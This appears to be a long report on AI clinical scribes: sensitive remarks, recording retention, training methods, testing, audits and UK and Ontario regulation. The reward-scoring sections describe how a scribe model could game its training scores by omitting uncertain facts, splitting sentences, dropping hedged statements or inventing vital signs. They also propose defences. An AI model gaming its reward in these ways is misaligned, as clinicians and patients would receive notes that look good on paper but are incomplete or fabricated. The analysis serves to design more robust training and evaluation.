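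Silently omitting sensitive details isn't always the most harmful option. For a woman whose abusive partner reads her patient portal, a scribe that records everything is more dangerous than one that leaves out the abuse. Silent omission is still a serious problem because it hides the gap from the signing clinician, the only reader who could fix it.

A clinic could also have an automatic rule that all its clinicians know about. If they know that the scribe never records immigration status, they won't read anything into its absence, and can add a line on the rare occasion when it matters. Such a rule would work badly for alcohol, which is relevant to so many illnesses and medicines that the doctor needs to know about each remark about it.

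### The drinking remark, twice

In the invented visit, the man's drinking matters to his treatment because it could raise his creatine kinase result. Suppose he had instead come to have ear wax removed and made the same remark on his way out.

| Option | Aching legs | Ear wax |
|---|---|---|
| Record everything | "Says he has been drinking more since his divorce. Amount not asked." Useful, though nobody interpreting the blood test needs the divorce | The same line is now in his record, and did nothing for his ear |
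| Drop it silently | The next doctor may blame the statin for a high result | His ear is fine, but his doctor may forget to ask how he is coping |
| Use general terms | "Says he has been drinking more. Amount not asked." | "Ask how he is at next visit", if the doctor said she would |
| Hold it back and ask | She keeps the drinking and removes the divorce | She leaves it out, or asks him whether he wants it there |
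| Stop recording | Too late, as he said it at the door | Too late |

For the aching legs, the best line keeps the drinking and leaves out the divorce. It should go under the history and shouldn't suggest that alcohol is causing the pain, because nobody said that. For the ear wax, the scribe should leave the remark out of the draft and show it to the doctor. The patient may have mentioned it because he wanted help, and a phone call would help him more than a line in the record.

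The scribe should ask in both cases. Otherwise it would have to decide whether alcohol matters to sore legs or to ears, which is a medical judgement it could get wrong without anyone noticing.

### When the patient asks to keep something out

If the man had added "please don't write that down", a very literal scribe might have drafted "Patient asked that his drinking not be recorded". That would reveal what he wanted to keep private and make him look evasive. The scribe should instead keep the remark out of the draft and show the doctor both the remark and the request.

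She won't always be able to agree. She may need to record something that affects his treatment or another person's safety, and the law may require her to report some things, such as suspected child abuse. She should tell him this at the time, so he can decide what else to say.

They could also agree to record the remark but limit who sees it. American patients can ask a provider to restrict how it shares their information. The provider can usually refuse, but it generally has to agree if the patient asks it not to tell a health insurer about care the patient has paid for in full. The provider can also keep a note off the portal if the patient asks. All of this is easier before the doctor signs the note. A participant in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus group study, wanted to review the scribe's note before it went into the chart. Once the note is in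 the chart, the right to request an amendment won't help the man much, because the remark is accurate.

### The recording that remains

Deleting the remark from the note leaves it in the audio and the transcript. Of the five options, only stopping the recording in time prevents any copy from being made. If a patient asks the clinician to stop recording partway through, the clinic still has to decide whether to keep what it has already recorded, as the law firm McDermott's *All about AI scribes* points out.

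A lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, shows how a patient can lose control of a recording. The plaintiff says that a clinic recorded his visit in July 2025 without his consent, and that he found out by reading his own notes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). The suit also claims that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent (KPBS, 2025). When he complained, the clinic allegedly told him that the audio would stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days and couldn't be removed sooner (*The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*). According to *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, the clinic offered to remove or change the note instead. These are allegations, but a clinic that controls its notes and not its vendor's servers could easily make the same offer.

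Patients also care what the vendor does with a recording. In the New York survey, 81.6% agreed to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after learning more about its AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. A class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio alleges that the vendor used recordings of visits to improve its products, as Van Alstin reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

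*Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025) reports that most American institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. This is an impression from conversations among colleagues and professional networks, since institutions haven't published their policies. They apparently do this mainly to keep transcripts out of malpractice suits, but deletion also benefits patients who said something sensitive.

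If the recording is deleted quickly, nobody can check the note against what the patient said. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose keeping the audio under restricted access for a short period, for instance until the clinician has checked the transcript, and then deleting it permanently. This is similar to the "contestability window" that Ursin and Salloch proposed. But the man with the aching legs might want the recording of his "maybe" kept for a few weeks and the recording of his drinking deleted today. Software could let the clinic erase one passage from the audio and transcript, unless the law requires the clinic to keep it, and log the deletion so that an auditor would know the gap was deliberate.

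The patient might not be able to hear the recording himself. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge, in one of the first such cases, ruled that exam-room audio is administrative, like a doctor's handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to it. Other courts may disagree, but if they don't, a patient could be unable to get a recording that lawyers can still request in a malpractice case, a possibility the Toronto researchers raise. Before telling a patient that something is off the record, a doctor should therefore check how long the vendor keeps the audio and who can listen to it.

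## How can a scribe be trained to write calibrated, neutral notes?

Developers need recordings of visits to train a scribe well, even though patients may want those recordings deleted. A signed note shows what the clinician accepted, but developers have to compare it with the conversation to tell whether it was faithful.

Developers can train a scribe on clinicians' own notes, on the edits clinicians make to drafts, on choices between two drafts, or on a score. They can also change the scribe's instructions without retraining the model. Each method can introduce its own fault.

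### Copying clinicians' notes

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate notes written by clinicians. The model receives the transcript of a visit, and training adjusts it until its output resembles the clinician's note for that visit. It learns the format, the vocabulary and roughly how much to leave out, but it also learns any faults in the notes.

Clinician-written notes can have many flaws. Fox and colleagues compared the notes in two public collections of simulated visits with the visit transcripts. All 53 usable notes from PriMock57, a British collection, and all 45 from ACI-Bench, an American one, had material discrepancies, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note. The British notes had 1,030 discrepancies of all severities, and the researchers graded 345 of them as critical. Missing facts made up 56% of the total, followed by errors and then uncertain statements recorded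 as definite.

A model trained to reproduce these notes exactly would learn to record a statement hedged with "I think" as a firm diagnosis. Some of the omissions are easier to defend, because a clinician may have left out a detail on purpose.

Clinicians' notes also contain things that nobody said. Hossain and colleagues split therapists' notes on 45 rehabilitation sessions into 862 claims and had five language models check each claim against the transcript. Most of the models found no support for 475 claims (55%). The therapists had watched how a patient walked, for example, without describing it aloud. A model trained to produce such claims from a transcript can only learn to guess them.

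One remedy is to train on notes written from the transcript. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) had two large models write notes for 300 Thai outpatient visits and trained a much smaller model to imitate them. The small model's notes covered 46.6% of the facts in the test transcripts, up from 38.4% before training. But the share of its statements that the transcript supported fell from 84.7% to 75.1%. Perhaps it learned to write as fully as the larger models but couldn't interpret a transcript as well.

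### Learning from edits

Edits look like a better signal, because they show what a clinician disliked about a particular draft. But clinicians edit for very different reasons. Suppose the doctor makes three changes to the draft about the man with the aching legs:

- She adds the instruction to keep taking the statin, which the draft had left out. The scribe should learn from this.
- She adds "consider thyroid disease", which she thought of but never mentioned. This may improve the note, but it would teach the scribe to add diagnoses that nobody had discussed.
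- She changes "he thinks" to "he claims". This would teach the scribe to doubt patients.

Edits of the second kind are common. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits documented with a commercial scribe. They estimate that clinicians added unsupported information to more than 45% of the notes. Software flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 of those and found that 80% of the flags were right. With a sample that small, the true share of notes with unsupported additions could easily be a third or a half.

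There is no public collection of real edits to scribes' drafts, so the researchers used hospital discharge summaries to study what such edits teach. They had GPT-5.5 edit AI drafts to match what clinicians had written, then trained three small models on the edits. Training on every edit brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

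Removing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for 10 patients and judged the untrained model more faithful than the model trained on every edit in eight cases, but more faithful than the model trained only on supported edits in just one case.

Only about 1% of the simulated edits changed how certain a statement was, so we can't tell from this experiment whether filtered edits would teach a scribe to keep hedges.

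The filter would also probably miss the change from "thinks" to "claims", because it removes unsupported changes to clinical content and this edit doesn't alter that content. A second filter removed edits that reflected one clinician's personal preference, but the sorting software matched experts' judgments about which edits were personal in only 13 of 25 cases. A habit that many clinicians share might not count as personal. The studies of edits at the University of California, Irvine, suggest that some habits are shared. Clinicians there added "refused" far more often than they removed it, and Zhou and colleagues found that they changed hedges in both directions.

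A developer could add a third filter for edits that change only who a statement is attributed to, how certain it is or how the patient is described, and keep the edits that the conversation supports. If the doctor said "likely" and the draft said "possibly", the filter should keep her correction. It should drop a change to "claims" if she said nothing to suggest that she doubted the patient's honesty. Nobody has tested this filter. It would matter less for edits that replace a patient's everyday words with clinical terms, the subject of *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), as long as the new term isn't also a new diagnosis.

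### Choosing between two drafts

In preference training, a person picks the better of two drafts of the same note, and the model becomes more likely to write drafts like the chosen one. This can teach things that are hard to put into a rule, such as how to arrange the items in a complicated plan.

But a rater who doesn't check the transcript will pick whichever draft reads better. Palm and colleagues' reviewers, for example, tended to prefer the AI notes despite flagging more of them for hallucinations. Training on those choices could reward a model for fluent writing even when it contains invented details.

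Some developers replace the human rater with a rule. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Wang and others that always ranks a note by Google's Gemini above one by the model in training. Jhaveri and colleagues consider such methods effective for style but limited in keeping notes factual. The trained model would also learn Gemini's hedging habits, good or bad.

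Pairs that differ in only one respect would give a clearer signal. One draft could say that the aches "may have begun" after the statin, and the other that they "began" after it. Fox and colleagues built their test of LLM judges from pairs with a single fault, and a developer could make training pairs in much the same way. One risk of this proposal is that a model might learn only to prefer "may", so some pairs would need a firm statement as the right answer.

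### Turning complaints into a checklist

A checklist replaces a general preference with specific questions. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) built one from comments by clinicians who use Abridge's scribe. Most of the researchers worked at Abridge. A language model turned about 7,700 comments on the assessment and plan into 97 yes-or-no questions. The researchers then merged duplicates, dropped questions that didn't apply to every visit, and tested whether a model could detect when a note failed each one. The final checklist had 25 questions.

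In 109 pairs of drafts, the drafts that clinical experts preferred scored significantly higher on this checklist. A 10-question checklist that a model wrote without the comments showed no significant difference between the preferred drafts and the others.

The new checklist was also 70% accurate at predicting whether a user had given one star or five, compared with 62% for the shorter one. But 62% of those ratings were one star, so always guessing one star would have matched the shorter checklist. The prediction also relied on which questions a user's comment related to, not on how the note scored.

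Two of the 25 questions cover whether the note separates the patient's statements from the clinician's, which helps with attribution. None covers whether the note is as certain as the speaker was. The researchers discarded a question about whether the section avoided "unnecessary and speculative language" because a model couldn't apply it reliably. That was fortunate, since a scribe could satisfy the question by deleting hedges such as "possibly".

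Other questions could reward invention. One is whether the goals of treatment and the expected outcomes are clearly stated, and there is no "not applicable" option. If nobody discussed goals, a note would need an invented goal to pass. Another question requires the section to leave out subjective patient statements, so recording the man's suspicion of the statin there would count against the note.

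Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues used the checklist to evaluate notes, not to train a scribe, so they did not test for these risks. A checklist made from complaints will also miss problems that users don't notice, probably including many omissions.

### Changing only the instructions

Prompting changes the model's instructions without changing the model itself. A clinic can read the instructions and reverse a bad change the same day, but it can do neither with training.

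In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) revised a scribe's instructions three times, after counting the errors in its notes on one simulated case. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of details recorded correctly rose from 57% with the first version to 74% with the third, but fell to 69% with the fourth, which the researchers had tailored to that family of models. Another model's share fell from 66% with the first version to 43% with the second, so instructions that help one model can harm another.

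Switching to a newer model helped about as much as improving the instructions. Across five cases with the same instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded 69% of details correctly and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recorded 80%. Omissions fell from 21.6% to 9.3%. Invented details rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, but with only five cases this increase could be due to chance.

Instructions also protect hedges only partly, as Du and colleagues found.

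### How a score can reward omission

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several drafts for each visit and software scores them. Training then makes drafts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If three drafts score 8, 7 and 6, the model moves towards the first and away from the third. What the model learns therefore depends on what the score measures.

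Suppose a visit establishes 30 facts that the note needs. A cautious note records 20 of them and makes no errors. A fuller note records 29 and makes one error. Two standard measures compare them:

precision = correct statements ÷ all statements in the note

recall = needed facts in the note ÷ all needed facts

| Note | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 20 facts, no errors | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
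| Fuller: 29 facts, one error | 29/30 = 0.97 | 29/30 = 0.97 | 0.97 |

A developer who penalises only unsupported statements rewards precision alone. A cautious note then scores higher than a less cautious one, even if it omits ten facts the next reader needs, and the model learns to leave out anything it might get wrong.

F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The fuller note scores higher, but F1 gives every fact equal weight. If the fuller note's one error is an invented aspirin allergy, the cautious note might be safer, so a good score also needs weights for severity.

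Kalavantavanich and colleagues got something like the cautious note when they rewarded their small model for using the same words as a reference note. The share of supported statements rose from 84.7% to 86.8%, but coverage of the facts fell from 38.4% to 33.9%. When they rewarded both support and coverage, coverage reached 61.4%, with 83.5% of statements supported.

Jhaveri and colleagues used F1 as the reward. On ACI-Bench, which their model hadn't seen in training, precision rose from 0.89 to 0.91 and recall from 0.65 to 0.70, so the trained model still left out about 30% of the facts. These results use the same measure as the training. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, but chose each model's notes almost equally often for factuality.

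*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a scribe rewarded for the overlap in medical concepts between its note and a reference note. This training raised all three reported scores, none of which directly rewards certainty. But "gout" and "possible gout" contain the same concept, so this kind of reward may give full marks to a note that states a possible diagnosis as certain.

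### Adding certainty and attribution

A developer could extend the score like this:

score = F1 − *a* × *C* − *b* × *W*

*C* is the average absolute certainty shift on the 0-to-3 scale introduced earlier, divided by 3. *W* is the share of statements that the note attributes to the wrong person. The developer chooses *a* and *b* according to how much each fault matters.

The bad note about the aching legs shifted three of four statements by two levels each and the fourth not at all. The average shift is 1.5, so *C* is 0.5. The note also presented the patient's suspicion as the doctor's diagnosis, which makes *W* one in four, or 0.25. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the note loses 0.375 points, almost as much as if its F1 had fallen from a perfect 1 to 0.6.

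This score is an untested proposal, and a model could game every part of it:

| Part | How a model could game it | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Split one safe fact into five sentences, so that an error counts for less | Count distinct facts |
| Recall | Record everything anybody said | Penalise trivial facts |
| Certainty | Leave out hedged statements, which then have no shift to measure | Charge as much for dropping a hedged statement as for hardening it |
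| Attribution | Write "it was discussed that", which names nobody | Count a missing speaker as a wrong one, unless the heading makes it clear |

The certainty term needs the most care. If the penalty for omitting a statement is smaller than the penalty for misstating its certainty, a model that can't tell "possible" from "probable" would do best by leaving the statement out. With equal penalties, its safest choice is to keep the speaker's own word, which is in the transcript.

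A model can also exploit weaknesses in how its notes are scored. For example, if an auditor model gave credit for a blood pressure without checking the transcript, the scribe would learn to make one up. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a way to look for this. A small model is trained to write notes using an auditor model's scores for each required element, and a stronger model checks the notes separately. The stronger model counts invented vital signs, and a note with three or more invented numbers is classed as a severe fabrication.

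### Drafting from tagged statements

A scribe could also settle who said what, and how firmly, before it writes any prose:

1. It lists the statements in the transcript. It tags each with its speaker, certainty and status, and keeps the speaker's own hedge and the place in the transcript.
2. It selects the statements that the note needs.
3. It writes each line from the tagged statements and links the line to its source.
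4. It marks anything it couldn't hear, or that the note needs and nobody said.

For the man with the aching legs, part of the list might look like this:

| Statement | Speaker | Certainty | Status | Line in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aches began after he started the statin | Patient | "Maybe" | Reported | "May have begun after he started atorvastatin" |
| The statin is causing the aches | Patient | Possible | Disputed | "He thinks the statin could be the cause" |
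| The statin is not the cause | Doctor | Probable | Disputed | "I doubt this because the dose is low" |
| X-ray of the legs | Doctor | None needed | Withdrawn | None |
| Creatine kinase test | Doctor | Firm | Ordered | "Creatine kinase ordered" |
| Exact dose of the statin | Nobody | Unknown | Not stated | "Dose not stated" |

Kalavantavanich and colleagues have tested parts of this design. In their method, the model first lists the facts, each with a short supporting quotation and one of six levels of clinical importance, and then writes the note. On 44 real visits to a Thai clinic, prompting GPT-5.4 to work this way raised the share of supported statements from 92.5% to 98.3% and coverage of the facts from 55.7% to 62.6%.

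Rewarding the list as well as the finished note helped the small model only slightly. On the same 44 visits, the share of supported statements rose from 88.3% to 89.4%, and coverage rose from 63.5% to 64.0%. The LLM judges used to measure these results also supplied some of the rewards, and the researchers had validated the judges against only one physician.

There is also evidence against listing facts first. Asgari and colleagues rejected a design that did this because it produced many hallucinations. The newer method uses stronger models and requires a quotation for each fact, which may explain the difference. But a wrong fact on the list can still end up in the note, where the attached source can make it look more trustworthy.

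The tags for speaker, certainty and status remain a proposal, since none of these experiments used them.

### Adding what the draft left out

The September 2026 system by Hossain and colleagues uses a list of this kind to repair a finished draft. The list comes from a knowledge graph, a map of the medical concepts in the transcript, and includes up to two supporting quotations for each missing concept.

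The revisions that raised recall, as reported earlier, also added a lot of text. Across three models, they added 4,703 claims to notes on 45 therapy sessions, or about 35 per note. Only about one per note recovered something the therapist had written. Precision fell in every test, and F1 averaged across the models fell on the therapy sessions.

The additions look better when checked against the transcript instead of the therapist's note: a language model found support for 75% of them. The rest, about nine claims per note, may include true statements that the checking model missed in a long transcript, but the researchers can't say how many. They had the note-writing model cite its sources for each addition but removed the citations before scoring, so the study can't show whether citations help clinicians catch unsupported additions.

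The graph helped beyond giving the model a second look at its draft. Recall on one measure was about 5% lower in relative terms when the researchers gave the model the whole transcript instead of the list of missing concepts. A scribe that used the list to ask the clinician about a few important gaps might keep most of the benefit without adding the 35 extra claims, though nobody has tried that with this system.

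### What the microphone misses

Training can't teach a scribe to report information it never receives, but a camera can supply some of it. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* compared the same model's performance on video and on sound alone, using 100 simulated medication histories that pharmacists recorded with camera glasses. The model got 98% of items right with video and 81% without, and omissions fell from 358 to 10. The biggest gain was in the strength and form of each medicine, which were right 97% of the time with video and 28% without, presumably because people seldom read a whole label aloud.

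The comparison is biased towards the camera, because the medicine packets were to hand in every interview and the researchers had refined their instructions using video. Errors in what the scribe did write fell only from 52 to 36, which could be due to chance.

With video, the scribe marked all ten omitted items as missing, so a pharmacist could see the gaps and fill them from the transcript and the report's still images. Its mistake about the prawn allergy was more dangerous because nothing in the note would prompt anyone to check it.

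## How should a scribe be tested before and during use?

In 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 vendors of AI scribes after testing each product on recordings of two simulated visits. All 20 products made errors, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Nine invented information, such as "no masses found", and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one visit, and six did so in both.

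These errors had little effect on who won approval. Note accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Supply Ontario, the agency that ran the tender, required 371 points overall but set no minimum for accuracy. A vendor could score zero for accuracy, lose another 139 points elsewhere and still pass. A vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario and full marks for everything else would have passed with exactly 371.

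The vendors also received the recordings, produced the notes themselves and signed a statement that nobody had edited the notes. A vendor could still have run each recording ten times and submitted the best note.

Supply Ontario accepted most of the auditor's recommendations, though sometimes with a weaker promise than the auditor wanted:

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy | Refused, as it considers the current weights appropriate |
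| Set minimum scores for them | Accepted, but the reply mentions only security and privacy |
| Require evidence of testing for bias | Accepted |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed, but will only "consider" them |
| Make clinicians confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note | Agreed, but will only study whether this is feasible |

Requiring a minimum score for accuracy would do more good than giving it more weight, so the refusal matters less than it seems to. Even if accuracy counted for a third of the points, a vendor could make up for inaccurate notes with a good training programme.

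The results are also old for this technology. They apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, according to C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), which summarises a meeting where the Auditor General presented the audit. Canada's later national scribe programme did include live demonstrations.

### Planted cases and their twins

Two ordinary visits may not contain a hedge, a change of mind or a disagreement, but a buyer can script test visits that do. The withdrawn thumb splint in the census by Fox and colleagues is a good model because the right answer is obvious to anyone in the room. As SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) puts it, the patient "hears both versions and understands which one counts".

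Each planted visit needs a near-identical twin without the difficulty. Otherwise, a scribe that wrote "possible" before every diagnosis would get full marks for preserving doubt. In the design proposed here, which nobody has validated, a scribe passes only if it gets both notes right:

| Difficulty | Planted visit | Twin | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "Maybe it started after the new tablets" | "It started after the new tablets" | The first note keeps the doubt and the second adds none |
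| Withdrawn plan | The doctor suggests an X-ray, then orders a blood test instead | The doctor orders both | Both notes record the blood test, and only the second has an X-ray order |
| Disagreement | The patient suspects the tablets and the doctor doubts it | The doctor suspects them too | The first note attributes both views and leaves the question open. The second records that they agree |
| Sensitive remark | The patient mentions drinking more as he leaves | He mentions the roadworks | The scribe holds back the first remark and asks the doctor about it. It doesn't ask about the roadworks |
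| Inaudible answer | A cough covers his answer about allergies | He clearly answers "none" | The first note marks the answer as unclear. The second records no allergies, without a mark |

The buyer should write down the pass conditions before anyone sees a note, because changing only the review standard can turn a low error rate into a very high one. These conditions should also cover borderline results. "X-ray considered but not ordered" should probably pass, because it is true. A note that omits the hedged statement should fail, because otherwise a scribe could pass by writing almost nothing. The condition for sensitive remarks depends on the clinic's policy, so a clinic that wants every remark in the draft would write a different one.

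The two recordings in a pair should be identical except for the planted lines, which the buyer can swap using audio editing software. If the notes differ, the planted lines are the most likely reason. But language models can write different notes from the same recording, so the buyer should run each recording several times, set the number of runs beforehand and count every run. Vendors shouldn't see the scripts, and the buyer should replace some of them every year in case a vendor has tuned its product to pass the test.

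Reviewers can use the same recordings to check each note for ordinary omissions against a fact sheet. But actors reading a script interrupt each other less than real people do, and a scripted test can't show how often doctors withdraw a plan in practice. Before anyone relies on the drafts, a clinic could next run the scribe silently while its doctors write their usual notes, as an Australian hospital did.

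### How many cases are enough?

A scribe that handles 300 independent withdrawn plans without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, its chance of passing all 300 cases is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cut-off, so they would say the test has ruled out failure rates above 1%, but not lower ones.

| Cases passed without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
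|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. The first row shows that Ontario could have learned little from a vendor that got both visits right. One failure in 300 cases would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the type of error and how often the situation arises. A clinic might accept that rate for errors about X-rays but not for errors about allergies. Canada's national programme covers about 1.2 million visits a month, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. If one in ten of those visits included a withdrawn plan, a 1% failure rate would put a false order or treatment into 1,200 notes a month.

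The cases also have to be independent. Running one script 300 times shows only how the scribe handles that script. Thirty scripts, each read by ten pairs of actors, make 300 recordings but not 300 independent cases, because a scribe that mishandles one script's wording may fail all ten readings. The buyer needs cases that vary in wording, illness and when in the visit the difficulty comes up.

### Which patients does it fail?

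A scribe can have a low overall failure rate and still work badly for one group of patients. If it fails in 1% of visits with 90% of a clinic's patients and in 20% of visits with the other 10%, its overall failure rate is only 2.9%. The buyer should report results separately by accent, language, number of speakers and specialty.

A scribe's performance is likely to vary with the patient, the type of visit and the specialty. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists regional accents, English as a second language and speech disorders as possible causes of poor performance. British GPs surveyed by Blease and colleagues were especially concerned about accuracy in complex and multilingual consultations. When a relative joins a visit, the scribe has another voice to identify, and a psychiatrist's notes depend much more on the patient's exact words than a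 surgeon's do.

A paired test can also isolate the effect of an accent, if speakers with different accents read the same scripts. Misrai and colleagues want vendors to publish word error rates for each language and population. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Publishing it would reveal some unfairness, but it gives "um" and "not" equal weight. A scribe that loses one word in a thousand has an error rate of only 0.1%, even if that word changes the diagnosis. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case in which a scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient was wrongly told of nerve damage.

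Splitting the results makes them less precise, because each group has fewer cases. If a buyer divides 300 cases equally among the five difficulties, each has 60, and a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 5%. If the cases are also divided equally among four accents, each combination has 15 and the limit rises to 18%. Few clinics could run 300 cases for every combination, so it makes sense for a national body to run the large test once and publish the results. A clinic could then add a smaller set of cases for its own patients.

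### Checking notes once the scribe is in use

Tests before purchase can't cover everything that happens in a clinic, so somebody has to keep checking real notes. NHS England tells organisations to audit notes continually and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

The basic check is to compare a random sample of notes with their transcripts. Misrai and colleagues set out rules for using transcripts to audit doctors' decisions, and several would suit an audit of notes. Under these rules, the sample would draw more heavily on high-risk visits and include every case of certain serious kinds. A second reviewer would look at disputed cases, clinicians could contest findings, and the results would stay separate from disciplinary procedures. Reviewers could also mark a case "indeterminate", which is useful when a note describes a rash that nobody mentioned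 aloud, since the doctor may have seen it.

Reviewers need the audio for some of the sample, because the scribe also produces the transcript. If speech recognition misses the word "null", the note will match the transcript and both will be wrong. Checking the audio requires keeping some recordings for a short time, despite the privacy risks. Reviewers should also see both the draft and the signed note, which would show how many of the scribe's errors clinicians catch.

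A small sample can't rule out rare errors. A clinic that checks 50 notes a month and finds no serious error has ruled out only rates above about 6%. After a year and 600 notes with no serious error, that limit falls to about 0.5%, provided the software hasn't changed. An automated detector can suggest extra notes to check, but a clinic that checks only flagged notes will never find the omissions the detector misses.

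Clinicians and patients will report other errors. Of the 141 scribe users surveyed by Blease and colleagues, 32% said they saw errors often or always, so a button for reporting errors in the draft would probably get plenty of use. Patients can report errors that clinicians have missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, describes several patients who noticed such errors. One, who worked in healthcare, found a misdiagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. Stanciuc reports that another summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and that a third recorded a doctor's advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

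Healthwatch collected only 44 stories, from people who chose to send them, and says it is unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do. A clinic can't calculate an error rate from complaints either, because many patients never read their notes. Complaints are more useful as a source of new test cases. For example, a clinic could turn the missing migraine instruction into a planted visit within a week.

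A clinic should also repeat the planted tests whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions, since a change that reduces one kind of error can increase another. It should compare the old and new versions case by case, because even if both fail ten cases out of 300, the new version may fail ten different ones, including three about allergies. The clinic can do this only if it knows about the change. In July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, wrote to hospitals advising them to secure contractual rights to check performance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. Without such rights, a clinic could run a short set of planted cases every month and look for sudden differences in the results.

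### Marks where the scribe was unsure

The kind of colour-coding Robert Wachter suggested would show a clinician which words the scribe was unsure about. A mark is more useful if it also gives the reason and links to that moment in the recording. A doctor who sees "Allergy answer unclear, 04:12" knows what to check, but can't work that out from a score of 92% for the whole note.

To find doubtful passages, speech recognition software can score how well each word matches the audio, and the scribe can draft the note several times and mark any statement that changes between drafts. Neither method catches an error that scores well and appears in every draft.

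The marks therefore need their own test. Suppose that 1,000 statements include 20 errors, and that the scribe marks 50 statements, 15 of which are wrong. It has marked three-quarters of the errors, and a doctor who checks every mark will find an error in 30% of them. Only five of the 950 unmarked statements are wrong, but doctors may miss those five if the marks lead them to read unmarked text less carefully. A buyer should test this by giving some doctors drafts with marks and others the same drafts without them, then counting how many errors each group leaves in.

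Each mark should stay in the draft until the clinician deals with it. If she can't recall the answer and can't ask the patient, the signed note should say that the answer was inaudible.

UK device rules probably wouldn't discourage a vendor from adding such marks. The MHRA gives the example of a product that reminds clinicians about potentially missing data and lets them accept or reject each reminder. It counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it to produce new information that affects clinical decisions.

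### What does an attestation prove?

Ontario's auditor wanted the software to require an attestation, which is a clinician's recorded confirmation that she has reviewed the note. This would show who accepted the note and when, and make it harder for an unreviewed draft to enter the record.

A clinician's confirmation can't establish that the note is right, or even that she read it. A note of 440 words, the average in the study by Anderson and colleagues, takes nearly two minutes to read at a normal speed. If she confirms it after ten seconds, the software's log shows that she didn't read it all, but a delay of three minutes doesn't show that she did, because she may have been answering the phone. Even if she reads the note carefully, she can still miss an omission.

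In Healthwatch England's poll, 69% of adults said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the notes. The experiments on how well clinicians review AI drafts suggest that this promise would reassure people more than it should. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates similarly object that the UK relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

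As part of training, a clinic could test how well its reviewers catch faults by giving them drafts of scripted visits, with known faults in the drafts. It could also replace the single confirmation with a few specific ones, such as "No allergies recorded. Is that right?" Questions like this make the doctor think about each fact, but she will stop reading them if there are too many.

### What do regulators ask for?

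The auditor cited the UK as a good example because the NHS had told its organisations to use only scribes registered with the MHRA as low-risk medical devices. In July, eleven weeks after the audit came out, MHRA guidance excluded scribes that only transcribe or summarise visits from the device rules.

The MHRA can classify two scribes with identical functions differently because it classifies them by intended purpose. A scribe sold as a way to summarise visits isn't a medical device, but one whose maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is. The RCP objects that the rules could treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them. The MHRA's position has some logic, since a doctor may trust a product more if its maker says it guides diagnosis. But both scribes could leave the same "maybe" out of a note, and the patient would be no safer with the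 one sold only for summarising visits.

In England, the NHS requires suppliers of any digital health product, even a scribe that isn't a medical device, to show that they have assessed its clinical safety. NHS England also tells hospitals and practices to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and make sure that users approve each output before anyone acts on it. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but they certify themselves, and it checks only that their submissions are complete.

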